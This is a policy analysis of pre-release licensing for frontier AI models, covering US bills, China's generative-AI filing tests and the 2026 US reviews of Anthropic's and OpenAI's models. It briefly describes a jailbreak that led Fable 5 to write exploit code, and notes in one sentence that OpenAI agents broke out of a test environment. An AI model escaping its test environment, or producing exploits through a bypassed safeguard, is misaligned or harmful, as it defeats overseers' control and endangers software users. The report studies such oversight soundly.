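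The regulator can also ask for another test before it approves or refuses. Statisticians call deciding when to stop testing an optimal-stopping problem. Abraham Wald worked out the basic answer in the 1940s, which is to approve once the evidence is good enough, reject once it is bad enough, and keep testing in between. Daniel Carpenter, who also co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, applied the idea to drugs in "Protection without Capture" (2004). In his model, the regulator learns how good a drug is as results come in. Approving early risks a mistake that is hard to undo and damages the agency's reputation, while waiting angers the patients and companies who want the drug. The regulator keeps testing as long as it expects the new information to be worth the wait.

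If Alder's q is 0.05% and its H is 1,000 times B, it already meets the simple rule, but the chance of disaster cancels out half of the expected benefit (0.0005 × 1,000B = 0.5B). Another test that caught nine in ten dangerous models would cut that expected loss to 0.05B, a gain of 0.45B. If Alder would otherwise be on sale for a year and its benefits came evenly, the test would be worth running if it took less than about five months. If Alder passed, one more test of the same quality would gain only 0.045B, or about 16 days of benefits, so the regulator should then approve Alder unless the extra test would take less time than that.

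The company usually pays for the research, and it gains from approval whether or not the product is good. Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani model this conflict in "Research and the Approval Process" (2019). In their model, the company stops testing as soon as its evidence meets the standard for approval. A regulator that decides case by case will accept a product once its expected benefit barely exceeds its expected harm, so on average the public gains almost nothing from the approval. Committing to a stricter standard in advance makes the company do more research, but if the standard is too strict, companies abandon products that would have turned out well. For AI, this is an argument for publishing the standard before a developer starts its tests, and for not lowering it when a popular model falls slightly short.

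### The burden of proof and the deadline

Competent testers may disagree about q. If one team estimates it at 0.01% and another at 1%, and the limit is 0.1%, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Drug companies have to show that their products are safe and effective, so unresolved doubt keeps a drug off the market. When a government can stop a product only by emergency order, a product in doubt usually stays on sale.

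The July FRONTIER text takes the second approach. The Commerce Secretary could issue a final order only after finding in writing, with the factual basis, that the model presents a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Officials would first have to apply any relevant testing methods the Secretary had already published. A provisional order would need only a preliminary basis. If the danger was not imminent, the Secretary could lack grounds to stop a model even though an independent assessor had concluded that its risks outweighed its benefits.

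Putting the whole burden of proof on developers would be much harsher for AI than it is for drugs. Tests cannot prove that a model will behave well, so a strict regulator might refuse most frontier models. If the government had the whole burden, it could stop only models in which someone had found a specific danger before release. A law could instead split the burden by requiring the developer's model to pass a published set of tests, after which the regulator could refuse approval only by identifying a danger the tests had missed.

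A licensing law also has to set out what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. The application can either take effect automatically or wait for a decision, and American drug law has used both rules. Under the 1938 act, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept an application for thalidomide from taking effect by repeatedly asking for more data. The drug, a sedative, turned out to cause severe birth defects. Since 1962 a new drug has needed the FDA's explicit approval, even if the FDA is late. Human trials, which come earlier, can still begin if the FDA does not object in time.

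In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework closer to the 1938 rule. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, analyses it provision by provision. Before public release, the most capable models would have to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed the statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

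Khan points out that this system would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI could finish two evaluations a month and five developers each submitted a model in the same month, a 30-day limit could let three of the five models go on sale unevaluated. A developer would also have little reason to answer CAISI's questions quickly, since delay could let the limit pass before the evaluation was finished. OpenAI would make the evaluation compulsory only after CAISI had enough capacity, which would reduce the problem but also postpone the requirement.

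Khan grants that OpenAI's design avoids "a single government censor" between a company and its users. Publishing the findings puts some pressure on the developer, which could still be liable for severe harm. But as Khan argues, neither prevents a catastrophe that an evaluator has warned about, and liability cannot undo one. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published a framework modelled on aviation safety, under which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed their tests. In October, however, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked to the press. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

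Khan's remedy for a missed deadline is a limited extension. If silence meant refusal, an underfunded agency could hold up every model without deciding anything. For Alder, a staged release would allow a compromise. If the regulator ran out of time, Alder could move up one stage, for example from 500 testers to 20,000 logged users, but not release to the whole public. The clock should run only while the regulator has everything it has asked for, so that a developer gains nothing by answering slowly. Deadlines can make reviewers rush, so a generous deadline with a firm default may be better than a tight one.

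### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI companies in 2023, introduced a narrower bill in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Because the bill set no standard that models had to meet, it was an early version of compulsory government testing more than of licensing. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

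By then Senate leaders were discussing a power to block releases. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their plan would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and would let the government stop certain models. The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the tests. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published her own principles, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that she too wanted the federal government involved in testing.

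Three more detailed proposals were on the table by December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy have a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

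| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Standard | The regulator's approval | Safety standards set by the government | No binding federal standard |
| Veto | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | The government can block dangerous models |

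An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government authorises to test or audit developers. Schiff seems to have considered something similar before writing his bill. In September, Schiff (2026) said in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

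Only the MONITOR Act is fully a licensing law, because it bars a model's release until it is approved. Private organisations assess the model and the government decides whether to approve it, a separation in line with the approval rule. How strict the licensing is depends on the standard for approval, and a regulator with no fixed standard could approve nearly every model or almost none.

The SAFE AI Act is firmer about the standard and covers much more than releases. CAISI could require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,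 2026). The bill is closer than the FRONTIER Act to what a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen requested in a September letter to Senate leaders: mandatory standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

Under the July FRONTIER text, the organisation would report at least every six months on whether a very large developer's precautions were adequate. These assessments would not be tied to releases, so a developer could release a model between two reports without seeking approval. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any problems, and the organisation would have another seven to say whether that was enough. The organisation would also have to send an extra report if a new ability undermined its earlier conclusions, and refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary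 within 72 hours.

The sponsors have said much less about appeals. The Senate negotiators would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court, and the SAFE AI sponsors promise due process. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order takes effect as soon as the government serves it on the developer. The order must state the criteria for lifting it and, where a fix is possible, describe the fix. Even if a law does not mention appeals, American companies can generally challenge an agency's final decision in court, but a two-year lawsuit will outlast most models. A quick review by independent technical experts, with the courts available afterwards, would be more useful to a developer.

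People who think an approval was a mistake have a harder time challenging it in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a group of doctors had no standing to challenge the FDA's decisions on the abortion drug mifepristone, because those decisions had not injured them. If almost nobody but a developer can sue over a licensing decision, an agency wary of lawsuits may find it easier to approve a model than to refuse it.

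None of the three proposals would work quickly. The SAFE AI Act would make emergency orders available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The July FRONTIER text gives officials 180 days to write the rules for verification organisations. Very large developers would have to hire one within a year of the first licence going to an organisation able to take a client. Compulsory assessment would therefore be at least 18 months away even if an organisation qualified on the first possible day, and it would never begin if none qualified. Under a licensing law like MONITOR, by contrast, nobody could release a model if approval became compulsory before there were enough testers.

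Congress is also deciding what happens to state laws in the meantime. Representative Jay Obernolte promised a uniform national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules when he introduced the original FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Khan warned in June that overriding state laws before a federal system was ready could leave a period with neither in force. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

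### Government and private testers

Drug companies run most of their own trials and the FDA checks the results. An AI regulator could work the same way, but a developer can test a model with nobody watching, which is much harder in a drug trial. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they picked.

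*Certified Safe*, the proposal modelled on aircraft certification, requires approval before a large training run and again before deployment, and leaves the developer to plan the experiments. Aviation also shows the risk of a regulator leaving too much to the company. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and a House committee that investigated the crashes criticised the resulting conflicts of interest.

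Government testers have an advantage in testing models for weapons and hacking risks, because they can use classified intelligence and work with the national laboratories. A government cannot safely tell a private firm everything it knows about how terrorists have failed to make a pathogen, for instance. But Khan notes that CAISI would need security clearances, secure computers and agreements with other agencies before it could use this material, and that many of these do not yet exist. It would also need access to the models, which developers now give it by agreement.

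Private testers would depend on the law for access. Under the July FRONTIER text, very large developers would have to give verification organisations unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Developers could impose only narrow security rules, and the organisations would have to report any important limits on what they saw. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to an earlier draft that such audits could put trade secrets at risk. An organisation that assesses several competitors would learn a great deal about all of them, but the FDA already reads the confidential files of rival drug companies.

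Skilled testers are scarce, whoever employs them. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government body can do this work well, but America may find it harder to hire enough people. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* describes a June 2026 forerunner of the FRONTIER Act that would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Khan thinks pay would strain this budget more than computing power would, because running a finished model is much cheaper than training one. If half of the money went on staff at $500,000 each, including overheads, CAISI could employ 100 people. It would have to compete for them with companies that can pay far more, and they would have to write standards and license private testers as well as examine models.

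A hundred people might still be enough for testing alone. Khan compares the proposals with FedRAMP, which uses accredited private assessors to check cloud services for the US government because there are too many services for officials to check. There are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be quicker to set up than a new private industry, and Khan thinks hardly any qualified private firms exist yet. But the number of tests could grow as developers release more versions and regulators start to cover internal use. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, so developers may need private testers before many are ready.

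Private testers' biggest weakness is that the companies they assess normally choose and pay them. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied how this affects environmental audits. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, although the true level was usually higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. Smokestacks are easier to recheck than AI models, so dishonest or careless AI audits might go unnoticed for longer.

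FRONTIER tries to deal with this conflict by having officials license only organisations that have shown they are independent of the AI industry. An organisation would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give it a reason to report problems. However, very large developers would still choose their own assessors, and there are so few of these developers that losing one could cost an organisation half its income. The regulator might also hesitate to revoke a licence if nobody else could take over the work. Victims could sue an assessor only for wilful misconduct, so a careless assessor would face little legal risk.

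Government testers have conflicts of interest too, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked at frontier laboratories and may want to go back. Khan recommends rules on recusal and cooling-off periods, and wants CAISI to have the final say over its testing methods even if companies help to develop them. Politicians can also pressure officials. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that under the July text the Commerce Secretary would appoint the chief AI regulator without Senate confirmation. The Secretary would also make the final decision on emergency orders and could overrule that regulator. A Secretary who wanted to help or harm a particular company could therefore make the decision personally.

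How thoroughly a private tester examines a model matters as much as who pays for the test. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A licensing law could require one of the higher levels so that a brief audit by a sympathetic firm would not be enough, but the highest level needs tools and access that auditors do not yet have.

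Government testing looks like the better choice for the most severe hazards, where secrecy matters and there are few models to examine. Private organisations could do more of the testing of safeguards and misbehaviour, provided the regulator assigned them and paid them from a levy on developers. The July FRONTIER text already includes a fee on large developers to cover the cost of registering them. For Alder, CAISI might test whether the model could help with biological weapons, while an assigned firm spent the same month trying to break the filters and watching how the model behaved on long tasks. If each also repeated a sample of the other's tests with its own methods, the regulator would have a better idea of what both might have missed. A disagreement would usually be a reason to keep testing, unless the harm from a longer delay was likely to outweigh the value of the answer.

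## China's registration test for generative AI services

None of the American bills has become law, but China has run something close to a licensing system for chatbots since 2023. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to test it against a list of forbidden content, give officials accounts to try it with, and wait for the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), to issue a filing number. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had a filing number, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

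### A filing rule that became a licence

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. Article 2 covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts research and internal use, so a laboratory can train and test a model, or a bank can give one to its own staff, without filing anything. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), a law firm's note on the rules, explains that officials added this exemption after public comments on an April draft.

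Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file under China's 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms. Those rules let a company file up to ten working days after launch, so the text reads like a duty to notify the government rather than get its permission.

The rules turned out to be much stricter in practice. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by the pseudonymous Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes a second procedure that the CAC set up alongside the old one, only for generative AI. Angela Huyue Zhang had reported that many firms merely had to register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan thought regulators were treating registration as licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied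 them. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan's reading, since officials get access before launch and can keep a model offline. By that account, China in effect has pre-market licensing, even if the Measures don't call it that.

The boundaries are vague. "Public opinion properties" covers practically every chatbot or image generator open to the public, and industry insiders told Bit Wise that some products meant only for businesses also had to file.

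### From self-assessment to filing number

The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the procedure:

1. The company notifies the CAC's provincial office and gets a filing form.
2. It assesses its own model and writes a safety report.
3. It submits the report with its user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. It also hands over test accounts, some with its extra content filters switched on and some without.
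4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is dissatisfied, the company changes the model or the paperwork and tries again.
5. The national CAC reviews both again. It then issues a number or sends the company back to the start.

The unfiltered accounts are a sensible feature because they let officials find out whether the model has learned to avoid a subject or a filter is hiding its answer.

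Much less is known about the officials' own tests, and Bit Wise found no official account of what they contain. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) cites a Financial Times report that CAC officials were questioning models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others on politically sensitive topics and on President Xi Jinping. An employee of a Hangzhou company described months of trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether every provincial office ran tests or some only forwarded documents, and a few lawyers said the CAC had handed the testing to outside agencies.

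### Thirty-one risks and six pass marks

The company's own assessment is far better documented. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003, came from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps nearly all of its numbers. It is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Both documents list 31 risks in five groups:

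| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
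| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. It writes at least 500 more that the model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should not refuse, and it revises the banks every month. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, for filtering. People and software then check samples of the model's answers and of the data it learned from:

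| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% |
| The same, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | 96% acceptable |
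| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |

A company must sample each source of training data before collecting from it and again afterwards, and drop the source if more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". It needs licences, contracts or collection records for the data it uses, and consent for personal information. If it trains on foreign data, it must mix in a reasonable proportion of domestic data. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and respecting copyright are hard to enforce.

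The limit on refusals is worth copying because a model that refused everything would fail this test, though it would pass most safety tests. The questions the model has to answer cover, among other things, China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot simply block politics as a subject and has to make sure the model gives acceptable answers.

The 90% mark is an average over all 31 risks, so a model can reach it while failing some risks completely. In a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum 20 on each commercial, personal-rights and service risk, a model could answer every question on ten of those risks unacceptably and still score 90%. Political content and discrimination get more questions, and the refusal test covers only those two groups. Both tests would probably catch a model that failed badly on politics, but they might miss one that gave dangerous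 health advice.

The company also writes its own test questions. The 2025 standard suggests optimising a model on a bank of risky questions and then retesting it as one way to make it safer, so the model may already know the questions. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide to the May 2024 draft, points out that the tests use plain questions and answers and do not require anyone to try to trick the model. The final version tests answers in the same way. Developers may hire an outside assessor, but insiders said in 2024 that practically none had.

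The standard is formally a recommendation, and provincial offices often want more than it specifies. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. Officials also run their own unpublished tests, which are probably the harder part of registration.

### How many services pass, and how long it takes

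The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC accepted another 497 in the first ten months of 2026, including 133 in September and October, or more than two a day. It can work this quickly because the test is standardised and the companies do most of it themselves.

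ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* says the review usually takes two to five months, and that a company whose application fails may need up to a year in all. Beijing's government said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the average there from four months to two (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Agents offered to prepare the paperwork for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) when the ChinaTalk writer posed as a student start-up that had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen model.

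Nobody outside the government can work out the failure rate, because the CAC publishes only successes. In May 2024 a Chinese news site counted 305 models, of which about 45% had been registered, but 60 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to release them. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and apply again. Some companies may therefore be stuck in the process indefinitely without being refused.

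An app that directly calls a model with a filing number goes through a lighter procedure, which officials call registration. The local office handles it, and according to the Guangzhou guide, the company need not submit a safety report. The app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. By the end of October 2026, 955 apps had registered this way. Registration is a practical way to decide who needs a license when one company builds on another's model, but it assumes that the app adds little risk of its own. This assumption is reasonable for forbidden opinions, which come mostly from the underlying model, but much less reasonable for an agent with access to a payment system.

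China has not solved the problem of new versions. The 2025 standard requires a company to repeat its own assessment after an "important" update but does not define "important". The CAC's notice for September and October lists 133 new filings and one changed filing. Chinese developers update their models far more often than that, so they must be filing many updates as new services or making them without a fresh national review, but the published figures do not show which. Extending a service to a new type of device can also require a filing. Apple completed one in November to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

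Many products seem to reach the market without filing. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's digest, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. This is over six times the number of services and apps on the two official lists, although some of the products may have broken rules unrelated to filing.

### Politics, weapons and loss of control

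China's test avoids the missing-indication objection because it doesn't depend on what a model is for. Officials list outputs that no user should get, whatever the purpose, and check a sample of the model's answers against that list. China has done this more than a thousand times, so a state can clearly test open-ended models this way.

The method suits political content unusually well. The government considers the text itself harmful, so an examiner can recognise the harm by reading. The government also decides what counts as a violation, which removes most arguments about the standard. It can tolerate some failures because filters and staff catch some of the model's mistakes, and one forbidden remark rarely does irreversible damage.

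Answers about weapons are harder to grade. For an answer about growing a virus, the examiner has to know whether the instructions would work and how much they would add to what someone could already do. A 90% pass mark would be far too low, because one good answer to the wrong person may be enough to cause harm. Loss of control hardly shows up in answers. Testers have to give an agent tools and a task and watch what it does, and the Chinese standard has no such test.

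A careful company might still test for some weapons content, since instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably count as promoting terrorism or as "other content prohibited by laws". TC260-003 went a little further. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no questions or pass mark for any of this, and the 2025 standard is weaker on severe hazards because it drops the passage.

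Other official texts have moved the opposite way, though with less force. In September 2025 Chinese authorities published version 2.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance, not a condition of filing. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added clauses on AI safety and development (Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025)). These commit the state in general terms to stronger risk monitoring but set no test for models. ChinaTalk judged in early 2026 that the CAC's rules and enforcement rarely stressed weapons or misalignment, and that leading Chinese companies' weak results on tests for these risks had drawn little official response. Zhipu, one of those companies, has paid NetEase to check its models for dangerous capabilities before release.

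In 2026, registration expanded most clearly to new kinds of product. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) describes rules for AI companions. The rules took effect in July and set safety duties from deployment through upgrades to shutdown. The CAC's autumn list includes one AI companion service and three services that run on phones. The government is also trying to speed up work on a general AI law, which could extend the review to severe hazards.

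The CAC already gets unfiltered access to models before launch, can hold a model back while the developer fixes it, and has companies revise their test questions every month. It could add weapons as a 32nd risk in the test, with expert graders, paid attackers and a far stricter pass mark. This would help most against models with poor safeguards, but it would still test only the answers a model gives.

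Addressing loss of control would require a bigger change to the rules, because the Interim Measures apply only once a company offers a service to the mainland public. They do not cover a product launched only abroad, a copy of a Chinese open-weight model running on a server in another country, or a model still being tested. If a Chinese laboratory's agents broke out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the developer would not yet have had to file anything.

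## The US government's release reviews in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to new AI models, although no law required its approval for their release. China's regulators, by contrast, hold chatbots back under written rules, even if they interpret them loosely. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after launch, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to offer its next models to only about 20 companies. By 9 July both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were available to the public, but the government had not explained what standard either had met.

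### From Mythos to the June order

In April Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. According to Tom's Hardware, the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic offered the preview through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to use the model for defence.

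By early May the White House was negotiating with the leading developers. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the companies were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". They had reason to expect such steps because an early draft of the President's order would have made government vetting mandatory. Tech Policy Press describes a May draft that made vetting voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days with each model. The order Trump signed on 2 June reduced the limit to 30 days.

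Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* concerns only hacking. Agencies had 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above it. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show such models to the government and work with officials to choose which "trusted partners" would get them early.

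In the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners". The government would see the model first, then the partners, then the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage may take, so a developer that followed it exactly could wait much longer than 30 days to reach the public. News reports generally describe the 30 days as a period before public release. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), for instance, mentions vetting "for up to a month before their public release".

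The order also provides that nothing in Section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite Section 3 as their authority for requiring a licence. But the order does not ban licensing, and a later section preserves any powers officials already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

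### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a government order under export-control law, which limits what companies may supply to foreigners. The order barred every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

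The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

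The concern turned out to stem from a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

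If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no advantage over tools already available. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check its claim. The government published no competing analysis. The jailbreak also does little to explain the ban on Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and whose users Anthropic had already vetted.

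Anthropic says that in the weeks before launch it worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking help. Anthropic had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely, and it argued that recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

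The company nonetheless trained a new classifier, a small separate AI system that screens users' requests and the model's responses. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes this single filter as the fix that ended the standoff. The 99% figure applies to one technique that the developer had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new jailbreaks.

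CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined Fable's safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment makes the order harder to understand. If the old safeguards already satisfied CAISI's researchers, the officials who imposed the controls either had not asked them first or were applying a stricter test than CAISI's.

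Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance hacking or other security-related abilities, and to their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government testing. Some of this continued existing work. But Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse such requests while its best product was offline, and most of the promises were unrelated to the flaw that Amazon reported.

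On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

US officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 after the company had been showing the model to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

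The next day, OpenAI opened a preview to customers the government had approved, around 20 companies according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. Officials published no criteria for choosing customers.

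The administration cited national security but gave little detail. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that the administration wanted time for intelligence agencies to find potential threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, as the company's most capable yet for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI put it below "Cyber Critical", a danger level in the company's safety policy.

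OpenAI complied with the request but wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The company complied because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had the go-ahead, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this the next day. OpenAI fully launched the model on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began.

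*Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not say what the company changed during its talks with the government. Altman thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next round to go more smoothly. Without a list of the changes, outsiders cannot tell whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers during the preview, so it might have made some of the changes without the review.

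| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government action | Order barring foreign nationals, 12 June | The same order | Request for a limited release, reported 25 June |
| Delay | 19 days, to 1 July | At least 14 days for some US organisations, longer for other users | 13 days, to 9 July |
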